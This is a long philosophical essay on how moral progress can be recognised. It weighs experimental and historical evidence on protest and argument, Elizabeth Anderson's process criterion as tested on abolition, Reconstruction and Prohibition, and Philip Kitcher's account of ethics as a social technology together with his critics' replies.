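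Wasow measured the presidential votes of white voters up to a hundred miles away, whereas the Los Angeles study measured a local vote on schools that included the rioters' neighbours. A riot can mobilise sympathisers nearby and frighten voters further off. Enos also cautioned, in an interview with Daniela Blei, that the effects of the 1960s riots may not carry over to protests today, because those riots were far more destructive than recent ones and took place when racial tension was near its peak.

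Nonviolent protest can also fail or backfire. The Poor People's Campaign of 1968, a peaceful movement for economic justice, on average had no discernible effect on congressional elections, but in the South its protests were associated with lower turnout and fewer Democratic votes. Biggs and colleagues cite other research in which protests polarised opinion or weakened support for democracy.

Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined fourteen American protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from guns to the climate, and found that most attracted much attention online without changing opinions or votes. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a policeman murdered George Floyd in 2020, which made people more likely to see racial discrimination as a problem and won votes for the Democrats. Some of the movement's support later faded, so a study that stopped early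 would have overstated the lasting effect, as with same-sex marriage. In polls by the Pew Research Center, 67 per cent of Americans supported Black Lives Matter in June 2020, and 52 per cent did in 2025.

### Experiments with moral arguments

Researchers can test the effect of an argument by randomly assigning who reads it, which they can't do with revolutions. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided more than a thousand students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read and discussed an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The other studied the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers then tracked what students bought on campus, which is better evidence than what they said they ate. Among students who had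 studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 25 per cent, and from 52 to 45 per cent for purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal. The other group's purchases did not change.

All the teaching assistants in the meat group were vegetarians, however, and many students had watched at least part of an optional film with scenes from factory farms. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2023), the assistants had various diets and only half the classes were shown such a film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and rose as much in classes that had not seen the film. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, with no change in a comparison group, though the film may have increased this effect. The purchase records covered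 only 113 of the students who took the classes.

The change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which economics students learned about the climate and health effects of meat. Meat fell from 58 to 54 per cent of their purchases and returned to about its old level by the end of the year. A lifetime of moral argument doesn't seem to improve behaviour much either. Professors of ethics behaved no better than other professors on measures ranging from giving to charity to keeping in touch with their mothers.

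Results on charitable giving are more mixed. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May 2022) compared arguments for giving with true stories about children whom charities had helped. In one experiment, described in Schwitzgebel's blog post *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), people had a one-in-ten chance of winning ten dollars and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read either a physics textbook passage or an argument that giving is a duty promised about four dollars. Those who read about Mamtha, a girl whose family had been enslaved in an Indian sand mine until a charity helped free them, promised about a dollar more. Adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

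The researchers wondered whether they had written poor arguments, so they held a contest, described in Nautilus, to find better ones. Some of the entries did raise donations. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, who wrote the winning entry, also took part in a separate test. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, offered Americans a chance of winning $100. People who read no appeal promised to donate an average of $36, those who read a philosophical argument promised $42, and those who saw a picture of a child in need promised $46. The difference between the argument and the picture could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the argument increased donations compared with no appeal is also not strong, because the researchers tested only for an increase, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant.

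Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that an argument, a set of facts and a story all raised donations, and that the story raised them most. When some people then read that a programme had been highly effective and others read that it had barely helped anyone, both groups gave about the same amount. The facts had affected how much people gave, but apparently not because people had reasoned about them. The British abolitionists also relied on vivid material. Clarkson recalled that their diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with hundreds of people packed into its hold, horrified people at once.

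So argument alone can change what people do, at least slightly and for a while. None of these experiments tested whether it can change a norm. A student can give up burgers without anyone's permission, and a donor risks only a few dollars that she may never win. By contrast, a planter who freed his slaves would have lost much of his fortune and quarrelled with his neighbours. The students in the meat experiments also argued with one another for fifty minutes, so their change of mind was partly due to discussion with other people.

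### Does Anderson generalise from one case?

Critics have objected that Anderson's evidence, mainly from the American South, is too limited to support a general conclusion about moral inquiry. A second case, British abolition, counts against a strong version of her view, since campaigners who appealed to conscience helped to end a profitable trade. But few of the people they persuaded owned slaves. Brown knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. Anthis and Anthis note that the countries and American states that acted before Britain had much less invested in slavery. Both observations fit a narrower claim, that argument seldom persuades people to give up a power they profit from.

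The Quakers are the best counterexample. Brown explains that these Protestants had owned slaves since they first arrived in America. Some of them began to argue that slaveholding was incompatible with being a Quaker. Other Quakers listened because the group had no fixed theology and made more room for dissenters than other churches did, and renouncing slavery eventually became a test of membership. Quaker slaveholders thus changed their own norm without a revolt by their slaves. But argument was not the only pressure on them, because a Quaker who kept his slaves risked his place in the community. The case resembles what Tam calls "We"-reasoning, and it suggests that argument works better on people with power when they also care what those making it think of them.

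### Groups that cannot protest

Another objection is that some groups have gained protection without mass resistance of their own. In 1822 Parliament made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly. In 1833, the year of the Emancipation Act, it barred children under nine from most textile mills, though the children had organised very little resistance. If only the victims' own resistance could correct a harmful norm, these laws could not exist, and norms that harm animals or people not yet born could never be corrected.

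Anderson can answer that others may use contention on behalf of those who cannot. Adult mill workers, for example, marched and petitioned for limits on children's hours, though they also hoped to shorten their own. This reply is fair, but it requires her to give up the idea that resistance works by making the powerful answer to the people they have wronged. The meat experiments also pose a problem for her account, because many students changed their minds after reading an article, even though they had complete power over the animals they ate and heard no protest from them.

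The laws show that argument and advocacy can win some protection for a group that cannot resist, but they also give some reason to think the protection will be limited when the full remedy would require other people to give up a great deal. The law of 1822 punished a man for beating an ox but allowed him to slaughter it. In the second meat experiment, 54 per cent of students came to think factory-farmed meat unethical, but meat still made up 42 per cent of the larger purchases. Unlike children, who can grow up and testify about what adults did to them, animals can never correct the people who speak for them, so those people may misjudge what animals need and not find out.

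### Which claims survive

Arguments can have an effect on their own. They have changed students' opinions and purchases, and sometimes donations, and they discredited an old defence of slavery. But British abolition suggests that argument is rarely enough to end a practice from which powerful people profit, a claim the classroom experiments do not test.

Protest can change policy, but its effect depends on who sees it and whom it brings to the polls, and it can help the other side. The evidence that protest changes moral belief is the weakest. The lasting effect that Mazumder found mostly disappears when researchers control for education, and much of what changes after a protest seems to be attention or turnout. Black Lives Matter did change opinion in 2020, but most of the other recent movements did not.

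This evidence gives Anderson better support for her view that contention is needed than for her explanation that it works by correcting the biases of the powerful. In Britain and Los Angeles, the change came mostly from third parties and new voters, many of whom may already have agreed with the cause. The Caribbean planters never conceded that they had been wrong, but Parliament outvoted them and paid them compensation.

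## How to tell moral learning from a mere change of norms

Parliament's vote to abolish slavery changed the law in the Caribbean, but a vote can replace one norm with another without anybody learning anything. It is circular to argue that abolition was moral progress because slavery is wrong and abolition ended it, since the argument relies on a belief that abolition itself helped to spread.

Defenders of slavery could have argued the same way. In the 1780s many slaveholders in Virginia, including Thomas Jefferson, called slavery an evil. In 1837 John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that it was "a positive good", and many white southerners came to agree. They could have called this change progress, saying that the South had got over its groundless guilt. They too would have been judging the change by the norm it produced.

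Some philosophers think people may rely on their firmest moral beliefs anyway. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2021) writes that nobody needs a moral theory to know that slavery and rape are wrong. That is a sensible starting point for someone deciding whether to resist an injustice, but it is less helpful to someone who wonders which of her own certainties may be mistaken, as Calhoun's were.

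Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, wants evidence of progress that does not depend on the new norm, so that someone who isn't already committed to the new values can recognise it. He compares this to medicine, where a person who doesn't accept modern theories of disease can still see that doctors have improved, because people live longer. The evidence need not persuade a complete moral sceptic, who would accept none.

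### Judging how the change came about

To find this evidence, Anderson asks whether people reduced their biases or tried the alternatives before settling on the norm. Before deciding which norm is right, an inquirer can therefore find out whether the people who imposed the norm had to answer those who lived under it, and whether anyone had experienced both the old arrangement and the new one.

The southern change of mind about slavery does badly on both tests. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist literature taken from the post office. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery, and several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Slaveholders had become surer of their opinion without having tried free labour on their plantations and found it worse, and they had made it harder for anyone to contradict them.

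Abolition is a better example of moral learning, though an uneven one. Former slaves published accounts of their lives, and freed people's work on their own land refuted the prediction that they would be idle. But enslaved people had no vote in the Parliament that freed them, so the British decision fell well short of inclusive inquiry.

Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that abolition was "unequivocal moral progress", a stronger claim than her criterion alone can establish. She is entitled to that judgment as someone who thinks slavery is wrong, but she can't also present it as the result of a neutral test.

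### Changes that correct an error

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) also judges a moral change by comparing what came before with what came after. He noticed that students who discuss moral disputes soon ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides must accept and that settle who is right. Deep disputes usually have none. Taylor thinks people can still show that moving from one view to another was a gain in understanding, if nobody could tell an equally convincing story about moving back.

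His model is a change in physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they looked in vain for whatever kept a cannonball going after it left the cannon. Physicists who came to think that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it could explain both the cannonball's motion and why the earlier search had failed. The Aristotelians could not similarly explain their rivals' success.

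Taylor finds a similar pattern in the decline of public torture. In the mid-eighteenth century, French crowds watched an executioner torture a condemned man to death. The spectators knew that pain was bad, but on Taylor's account people also believed that a terrible crime disturbed an order built into the universe and that a terrible punishment restored it. Once they stopped believing in that order, they lost the reason that had outweighed the pain. Taylor grants that other things also made people gentler, but on this point the reform corrected a mistake and did not require a new value.

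The argument works because both sides already cared about pain, and Taylor thinks opponents usually share something like this. Even the Nazis, he observes, did not attack the ban on murder directly. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger. Critics can refute such claims and so leave the killer with no excuse that he himself would recognise. Taylor concedes that some cultures may have too little in common for such arguments to work.

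A feeling of having escaped from error is not enough to show moral learning, however. People who join a cult often say that they were confused before and now see clearly. Haslanger values consciousness raising, in which people compare their experiences and come to see their circumstances in a new way, but she insists that not every new way of seeing has good grounds. Taylor's account therefore needs some independent check on whether the supposed error really was an error, and Anderson's questions about how people came to their new view can provide part of it.

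### Where different values flourish

Smyth extends this kind of reasoning to five centuries of history. He contrasts emancipatory values, which call for freeing people from domination, with natural order values, whose adherents care little about people at the bottom of a hierarchy because they regard them as naturally inferior. In his account, three developments made emancipatory values possible. People paid more attention to their inner lives, partly because novels encouraged them to. They acquired more money, tools and knowledge. They became better able to travel and organise. Severe oppression then drove them to defend themselves.

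Resources greatly affected what rebels could achieve. The authorities killed about 100,000 of the estimated 300,000 German peasants who rebelled in 1524 and 1525. Most participants in the German and Austrian revolutions of 1848 suffered nothing worse than exile, and they won some lasting changes, including public trials by jury.

Smyth argues that natural order values have flourished where most people were poor, isolated and unable to express what they felt. No other kind of knowledge grows under such conditions. Mathematics, for example, does not improve when people are hungry and isolated. Anyone who believes in natural hierarchy therefore has to explain why that belief has done best where most people had the least opportunity to think, feel and cooperate. Smyth does not argue that emancipatory values are correct because they protect the vulnerable. That argument would assume that the vulnerable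 deserve protection, and a slaveholder could defend his own values in the same way, by praising them for keeping him in charge.

Smyth describes his history as sketchy and selective, and he claims only that emancipatory values are better supported than their rivals. Plantation slavery is a problem for his account, because it expanded in the age of the novel and the printing press, and its defenders included some of the best-educated men in America. He can reply that they kept the enslaved majority on the plantations ignorant and immobile. It is harder to rule out that the pattern he describes arose because people with more money and better means of organising are more likely to get what they want, whether or not they are right. Smyth himself calls the ideal of emancipation the most effective defensive weapon of its kind that anyone has designed, but people can also use an effective weapon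 in a bad cause.

### The overthrow of Reconstruction

During Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War, Black men in the South voted in large numbers for the first time, and perhaps two thousand of them held public office. White Democrats held mass meetings, shunned white Republicans and formed armed clubs to end this. In 1873, at Colfax in Louisiana, a white force killed between sixty and a hundred and fifty Black men, many of whom had already surrendered. In the Mississippi election of 1875, after months of violence, Yazoo County, where most people were Black, recorded seven Republican votes. By 1877 Democrats controlled every state of the former Confederacy.

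This movement was a form of contention, and it succeeded. Anderson counts litigation, protest and even revolution as contention, so she can't exclude the movement merely because of its methods. Its leaders also said they were resisting tyranny, and could point to federal soldiers and to former Confederates whom Congress had barred from office. They even claimed to have learned from an experiment, saying that the South had tried Black suffrage and that the result was corruption and debt.

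But the movement did not correct the bias of people with power. White landowners had kept most of the land, and white men could attack Black voters with little fear of punishment. Prosecutors indicted nearly a hundred men for the Colfax massacre and convicted three, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case in 1876. White Democrats used violence to avoid answering to the people they governed.

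White Democrats had not learned from a fair trial of Black suffrage either. A trial of the kind Anderson recommends would have let everyone affected help interpret the results. Black voters knew better than anyone what the vote had done for them, but white Democrats used violence, and later the law, to stop them from expressing their judgment. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Democrats would not have needed to exclude these voters if the voters had agreed with them. A historian can establish all this without first deciding whether white supremacy is wrong, so we can show that the overthrow fails Anderson's criterion without appealing to its outcome.

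The criterion also counts somewhat against Reconstruction, because Congress imposed it through military rule over the objections of most white southerners. But Anderson is comparing processes, and more of the people affected by the laws could vote, testify and stand for office under Reconstruction than before it or after its overthrow.

A determined white supremacist can reply that he never regarded Black voters' opinions as evidence. If he means that they were incompetent, the record of Black legislators, who helped create the South's first statewide public schools, counts against him. If he means that their interests don't matter however competent they are, no fact about the process will refute him. Taylor's method does not help much here either. Many white supremacists made excuses of the kind Taylor describes, but the president of Mississippi's constitutional convention of 1890 said openly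 that the delegates had come to exclude Black people.

Anderson's contractualism treats everyone's acceptance as relevant from the start. Her criterion therefore presupposes that the objections of everyone affected count, though it does not presuppose that Reconstruction was better than what replaced it. Whether everyone's objections count was a large part of what the two sides were fighting about. Someone can grant that they do for a modest reason, that people who live under a norm know things about it which others do not. This makes their testimony relevant to what the norm does, but someone who accepts this may still not care what it does to them.

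### Prohibition and its repeal

The American ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. It tests the criterion differently, because a mass movement won the ban and most voters later turned against it. Women had led much of the temperance movement since the 1870s. Many wives had little protection against a husband who beat them and spent his wages on drink, and most could not vote. They were making a claim against people who had power over them. About half the states had also tried bans of their own by 1917. Someone who applied Anderson's criterion in 1919 would have found a good deal in the movement's favour.

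She would also have found reasons for caution. Wartime hostility to German Americans, who owned many of the breweries, made it harder for opponents to be heard. State legislatures ratified the amendment without having to consult the immigrant workers whose saloons and beer gardens it would close.

Supporters of Prohibition had predicted less crime and poverty as well as less drinking. Illegal sales are hard to estimate, but drinking seems to have fallen steeply at first and then partly recovered. Deaths from cirrhosis of the liver stayed below their earlier level. Gangs grew rich, and some people died from drinking poisoned industrial alcohol. The police tended to arrest small sellers, many of them poor or foreign-born, while wealthy drinkers bought alcohol freely.

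Some supporters of Prohibition changed their minds because of what they saw. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once hoped the ban would protect her sons, founded a women's organisation for repeal in 1929. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who did not drink and whose family had given money to the campaign for the ban, came out for repeal in 1932. He said that drinking had increased and that illegal bars had replaced the saloons. He was right about the bars but probably wrong about drinking in the country as a whole, so even a sincere convert could learn something false from the experiment.

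Economic interest also played a part. During the Depression, people expected repeal to bring jobs and tax revenue, and some rich opponents of Prohibition hoped that a tax on drink would reduce their income tax. Still, the process of repeal had advantages over the one that produced the ban. Women could now vote nationwide, except where states excluded them because of race, and people had lived both with and without the ban. States held special elections for the conventions that decided the matter, and nearly three-quarters of the voters chose delegates who favoured repeal.

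Most voters learned that this national ban did more harm than good, not that the wives had been wrong to complain. Many states licensed bars more strictly after repeal or limited the brewers' control over them, and Mississippi remained dry until 1966. In 1937 Congress effectively banned marijuana, so its members either drew no general lesson about prohibiting drugs or thought marijuana was different. Temperance campaigners could fairly say that voters had judged visible harms, such as gang murders, more carefully than the violence in private homes that the ban was supposed to reduce.

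Prohibition shows that a movement can have a real grievance and still choose a bad remedy. It also shows why Anderson's account needs experience as well as contention. The women's protest gave people good reason to believe that drink was harming families, but only trying a national ban could show what it would do.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can say that these comparisons rely too much on records the winners controlled. After Reconstruction was overthrown, the historian William Dunning and his students at Columbia University described it as a period of misrule by people unfit to govern, and generations of schoolchildren learned that version. In New Orleans the winners put up a monument to an armed rising against the state's Republican government. An inscription added in 1932 celebrated white supremacy, and the city did not remove the monument until 2017. If white southerners had kept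 their power, perhaps Americans would still call the overthrow progress. On this view, contention decides who has power, and the people who gain it call the result moral learning.

Many historians would sympathise with at least part of this. *British Abolitionism and the Question of Moral Progress in History* (Yerxa, 2012) collects essays on whether the end of the slave trade was progress, a subject most historians avoid. They prefer to explain events by contingency and human choices, without assuming that history has a direction.

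Pragmatists can reply that the sceptic uses the distinction she rejects, because to complain that the winners distorted the record, she has to be able to tell a distorted record from a better one. The losers also left evidence. In 1871 and 1872 a committee of Congress published thirteen volumes on violence in the South, including testimony from many Black witnesses. W. E. B. Du Bois challenged the Dunning version in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), when white supremacists still governed the South. His criticisms were sound decades before most white historians accepted them. Haslanger likewise says that a well-founded criticism of society may fail politically.

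The claim that contention only shifts power also fits badly with the history of Prohibition. Sabin and Rockefeller had supported the policy, and they changed their minds when their predictions about it failed, not after losing power to the brewers.

This reply doesn't answer all of the sceptic's case. People today find it obvious that a judgment about a norm is less reliable when it excludes those the norm affects, but they came to think so in societies where abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights movements had won. If those movements had lost, textbooks might list sympathy for the oppressed as a bias to correct. Psychologists can offer independent evidence that power makes people overconfident or inattentive, but they can't show by experiment that everyone's interests deserve weight. Some defeated groups also left no testimony, so nobody can check what their objections would have been.

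### Truth, confidence or a ranking

Anderson claims only "greater confidence" for the criterion's results, not that it establishes a norm as true or correct. Even her comparison with drug trials is too favorable to the criterion in one respect. Researchers can run trials of the same drug with and without blinding, count how many patients recover, and measure how far the results differ. Ethics has no equivalent count that both sides would accept, so nobody can say how much more reliable a moral judgment becomes when the people it affects take part.

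The most secure part of Anderson's account is its ranking of methods, which puts hearing the people who live under a norm above silencing them, and trying an arrangement above only imagining it. This ranking supports some confidence in the results of the better methods, but how much depends on the kind of mistake at issue. Confidence can be high when the disagreement was about facts, such as whether freed people would work or whether a ban would put criminals out of business. It is lower when people agree about the facts but weigh them differently. In 1933 Americans had good evidence about the effects of Prohibition, but they could still reasonably disagree about how much freedom a moderate drinker should give up to protect someone else's family.

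## Ethics as a social technology for solving problems of living together

Anderson judges a change of norms by how people arrived at it. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher asks instead what norms are for. He thinks people invented ethics, as they invented tools, to deal with a difficulty in living together, and that they make progress when their norms deal with it better. If he is right, people could recognise progress without assuming that today's moral beliefs are correct, just as they can see that one axe cuts better than another. Several philosophers disputed this in a 2012 issue of the journal *Analyse & Kritik*, where Kitcher replied.

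### How the rules may have begun

Kitcher starts from the social life of chimpanzees and bonobos, which he takes to resemble that of early human ancestors. Kitcher (2012) explains in *Précis of The Ethical Project* that adults and young of both sexes could live together like this only if they had some capacity for psychological altruism. Suppose a woman finds berries and would have eaten them all, but sees that her companion is hungry and now wants to share. She is a psychological altruist if his hunger changed what she wanted, but not if she shares to get his help tomorrow. Clavien (2012), in *Kitcher's Revolutionary Reasoning Inversion in Ethics*, distinguishes this kind of altruism from others. Biologists, for example, usually ask how much an act harms the animal and benefits others, whatever the animal wants.

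Such altruism is limited. The woman may share with her sister but not with a newcomer, or share roots but hide meat. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when she ignores a need she can plainly see. These failures cause quarrels, and apes make peace by grooming one another. At times of great tension, chimpanzees may huddle together for up to six hours a day. This leaves less time for everything else and keeps groups small.

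At some point, human ancestors became able to stop themselves from doing things they recognised as likely to cause trouble. Kitcher calls this capacity normative guidance. He thinks it began with fear of what others would do, and that successful groups later added pride, solidarity and respect for ancestors or gods. A god who sees everything gives people a reason to behave when they are alone. Kitcher imagines the members of a band discussing their troubles at a calm moment and agreeing on rules. The band needed every adult, so a rule had to be acceptable to all of them. The earliest rules probably required people to share scarce food and forbade them to start fights.

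Kitcher dates the beginning of ethics to at least fifty thousand years ago, long before anyone wrote rules down, and his account of the time in between is partly guesswork. In his account, a band that shares food wants more of it, so its members divide up the work and begin to trade with a neighboring band. Trade requires them to protect outsiders, at least during visits. Difficult jobs require courage and industry, which people come to admire in everyone. Kitcher calls this a "how possibly" explanation. It is meant to show that complex moral ideas could have developed without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving moral truth, not that they developed in exactly this way.

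### Progress without a destination

For Kitcher, a thing has a function when it deals with a problem, whether or not anyone understands the problem. The first people to make rules noticed their quarrels but did not know that limited altruism caused them. Even so, the original function of ethics was to remedy failures of altruism.

Solving one problem often creates another. Kitcher compares ethics to transport. People built cars and aeroplanes to travel faster and further, and then needed roads, signals, driving lessons and insurance. Engineers can improve all of these, but there is no perfect transport system for them to approach, so they make progress *from* particular problems rather than *to* an ideal. Similarly, the division of labour helped to feed everyone and also gave people new ambitions, so ethics acquired the further function of making richer lives possible.

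Kitcher rejects the Discovery View of progress partly because it fits badly with what reformers did. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker, drew up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman at his employer's request, and afterwards felt uneasy. Physicists can explain how X-rays made a screen glow when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. Kitcher finds no comparable explanation of how the wrongness of slavery affected Woolman but not the thousands of others who did similar business. Woolman became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery.

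This argument works best against people who think of moral truths as something like undiscovered objects. In her London Review of Books review of *The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan points out that leading defenders of moral truth, including Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, do not think of them this way. They hold that a moral claim can be true without describing any object, as "two plus two is four" arguably is, and nobody expects numbers to have physical effects. But Kitcher can still ask why Woolman should have trusted his own uneasiness over his neighbours' calm, and Woolman himself seems to have thought he needed to talk to them.

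Kitcher keeps a place for truth by defining it in terms of progress. A moral statement is true if people would adopt the corresponding rule in making progress and would keep it however much further progress they made. His main example is the statement that honesty is good. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) objected that circumstances might change so much that people no longer had the problem a rule was meant to solve. Kitcher replied that people will need honest information as long as they live together and depend on one another, and that "fully self-sufficient angels" would have no use for ethics.

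Belief in a god who punishes secret theft may reduce theft even if no such god exists. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that on Kitcher's theory giving up such a belief need not be progress, because the belief may serve its function better than the truth would. Kitcher could answer that this belief also did harm, since it let some people claim special knowledge of what the god wanted. This is a good reply about that belief, but it does not cover a harmless falsehood that makes people kinder.

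### Punishing a killing

One of Kitcher's examples of progress is a change in the law of retaliation. In an early version, if one man of rank killed another's child, the killer's own child had to die. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, applied the same rule to some accidents. If a house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son had to be put to death. Later laws punished the person responsible instead.

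A killing is an extreme altruism failure, and it tends to cause others because the victim's relatives may take revenge on several people. A rule of one child for one child partly addresses this problem by limiting the revenge. But it creates a new altruism failure, since the child who dies has harmed nobody and nobody has considered what he wants. A rule that the killer dies instead still limits revenge and gives people a reason not to kill, and it spares the child. It performs the old function better and does not obviously perform any other function worse. Kitcher can therefore call the change progress without saying that anyone discovered a truth about individual responsibility.

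The replacement of blood feud by compensation is a more complicated case. In a feud, a dead man's relatives kill the killer or one of his kin, whose relatives then have a death to avenge. Early English laws set a price that the killer's side could pay instead. Payment could stop the killings, and it gave the victim's family something to live on. But somebody had to set the price and enforce payment, and a rich man could now afford to kill. In Wessex, the price was 1,200 shillings for a nobleman and 200 for an ordinary free man. The rule made everyone safer, but it also set the value of most people's lives at a sixth of a nobleman's. Whether it was progress overall depends on how much each of these effects matters.

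Laws on injury did not change in one direction either. The laws of Ur-Nammu, a Sumerian king who ruled about three centuries before Hammurabi, required a man who destroyed another's eye to pay half a mina of silver. Under Hammurabi's laws, a man of rank who did this to an equal lost his own eye. This is consistent with Kitcher's view that moral progress may be very rare.

Buchanan complains that Kitcher never explains how the function of ethics produced any of the changes he praises. The retaliation case supports this complaint, because nothing in the scheme explains why lawmakers began to care about the killer's child. In *Afterthoughts* (2012), his reply to the critics, Kitcher accepts that he has not explained how such changes come about. He says he was trying to explain what progress consists in rather than how people achieve it.

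### Kitcher's corrections and the problem of prehistory

Kitcher also conceded in his reply that his account of the origin of rules was probably too simple. Before they had any rules, human ancestors may already have cooperated more than chimpanzees do. He regretted writing so much about rules, when stories about admirable people also teach conduct. He agreed with Buchanan that he had neglected moral reasoning. In his account, people around the campfire make complaints and suggestions, but he does not show them asking whether a new rule fits their existing ones or defending it against objections.

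He went further in the abstract of a later lecture, in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), where he names his principal errors as "my overemphasis on linguistic exchange and on the notion of altruism". He proposes to correct them with the work of Patricia Churchland, Sarah Hrdy, Michael Tomasello and Kim Sterelny. Hrdy, an anthropologist, emphasises that human mothers had help raising their children. Tomasello, a psychologist, studies how people form shared goals, and Sterelny, a philosopher, stresses the importance of foraging together. People who already did these things would have shared many expectations before anyone proposed a rule.

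Critics had raised the points that both corrections address. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues cite work in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how patterns of behaviour spread, which shows that conventions can develop without discussion. For example, people who keep meeting on a narrow path may all end up keeping to the same side. None of them has to give up anything for anyone else, so it is odd to call their collisions altruism failures. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that ethics originally had the broader function of helping people coordinate.

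Kitcher replied that coordination usually breaks down because someone is not responding to others. He also said he wanted to explain how people came to judge conduct by rules, which is different from behaving in an orderly way. The distinction is fair, but the path example is still a problem for his view of ethics' original function. He can say that ethics began with altruism failures in the strict sense, but that leaves out some of the problems early groups faced. Or he can count every failure of coordination as an altruism failure, but then the term means little more than trouble between people.

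O'Connor and colleagues find another gap in Kitcher's account of the origin of punishment. When a man takes too much meat, the others may beat him because they are stronger or because they think he deserves it. They have a moral idea only in the second case, and O'Connor and colleagues think Kitcher moves from the first case to the second without explaining how the change happened.

A possible history may be enough to show that ethics *could* have natural origins, but Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Ethical Project* points out that Kitcher's theory of progress depends on what function ethics actually had. Norms might have begun as ways of avoiding parasites and poisons, or of not disgusting the people one ate with. Braddock and Rosenberg think that ethics solved other equally basic survival problems long before the date Kitcher gives.

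Kitcher claims to have better evidence for this part of the story than for the part about trade and virtue. He relies on studies of apes and of hunter-gatherers, especially the !Kung of southern Africa, who take elaborate steps to keep anyone from becoming too important. Buchanan objects that many small-scale societies treat women as inferior, and that a band would have listened more to an outstanding hunter than to a weak one. Kitcher answers that the evidence on women is controversial, and cites accounts of the lives of !Kung women. These accounts show that a small society can be fairly equal, but not that most human groups were fairly equal fifty thousand years ago. Kitcher needs something like that broader claim to say that the first rules took account of everyone.

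### Why an original function should matter now

Even if Kitcher is right about prehistory, it does not follow that people should now use ethics for its original purpose. A town that built walls to keep out armies may preserve them today because visitors like them, and nobody would call it progress to make them harder to climb. O'Connor and colleagues suspect that Kitcher has picked out the parts of moral history that match his own values and then treated history as support for those values. They also point out that people call abolition progress because it agrees with what they care about most, and would do so even if it had broken with everything that came before.

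Srinivasan makes a related complaint about Kitcher's treatment of feminism. Kitcher writes that people learned that many women wanted public lives and that satisfying this wish did not ruin family life. This may explain why opinion changed, but in Srinivasan's view it does not justify equal rights. She says equal rights are justified because women and men are equal.

Kitcher denies that he is trying to derive moral conclusions from facts alone. Everyone who thinks about ethics already has some moral commitments, and the practical question is how to revise them in light of new information. He compares this to the two decades in which chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning things released. They had no formal proof that they should change their theory, but they had good reasons. Similarly, someone who learns where her norms came from may see that some of them no longer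 do what she values them for.

Kitcher adds that the original problem remains. People across the whole world now depend on one another and still ignore one another's needs. He asks anyone who rejects ethics altogether what they would put in its place, since the only alternative he can see is the anxious social life of apes. O'Connor and colleagues reply that a determined rebel might welcome a leap into some unknown form of life.

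Kitcher's best reply is that the problem persists, but this makes the history much less important. Doctors treat malaria because it makes people ill now, and they would treat it even if it had first appeared last year. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* considers this option for Kitcher and calls it "simple pragmatism". Someone who takes it gives up the claim that ethics answers to a purpose older than any present culture, but can still hold that norms are tools and that people can find out how well they work.

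### Peace through oppression

Kitcher holds that the underlying problem is people's limited responsiveness to one another, and that the quarrels caused by altruism failures are only symptoms. This is his reply to the objection that a ruler could solve the problem by terrifying anyone who complains. Such repression hides the symptoms but leaves the problem untreated, so it does not perform the function of ethics at all.

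Buchanan thinks this reply confuses two possible functions. One is to avoid the trouble that altruism failures cause, such as fighting and wasted time, and the other is to remedy the failures whether or not they cause trouble. In a band where every adult could refuse to cooperate, the only way to avoid the trouble was to take everyone's wishes into account. Once some people have enough power to ignore others safely, they can protect themselves from the trouble without remedying the failures. Buchanan says that the world's richest people are very good at this. Kitcher therefore has to explain why powerful people should care about the failures themselves. If he assumes that everyone's wishes matter, he assumes a moral principle when he meant to explain where moral principles came from.

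Kitcher answers that he assumed only a fact about human beings, that their limited altruism frustrates nearly everything they want to do together. Early groups had to deal with this at its source, and they worked out for themselves whose wishes to satisfy and how far. This clears him of assuming equality from the start, but it does not answer Buchanan's question about people who no longer need the cooperation of those they ignore.

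In *Function and Truth in Ethics*, Smith takes the function of ethics to be ending those altruism failures that interfere with cooperation. Men who have more power than women would then need to give up only enough to keep women cooperating. If everyone comes to believe that women are men's equals, women may even press for less, because they trust men to make the remaining changes willingly. On this theory, the belief in equality would be useful but false. The true belief would be that women are men's equals to the extent that cooperation requires. Smith thinks it would likewise be false that relieving pain is good wherever it occurs, since people can ignore a great deal of animal pain and still cooperate with one another.

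Kitcher would say that Smith is wrong about the function of ethics, which is meant to make people more responsive and not just more cooperative. But Kitcher then faces Buchanan's question again.

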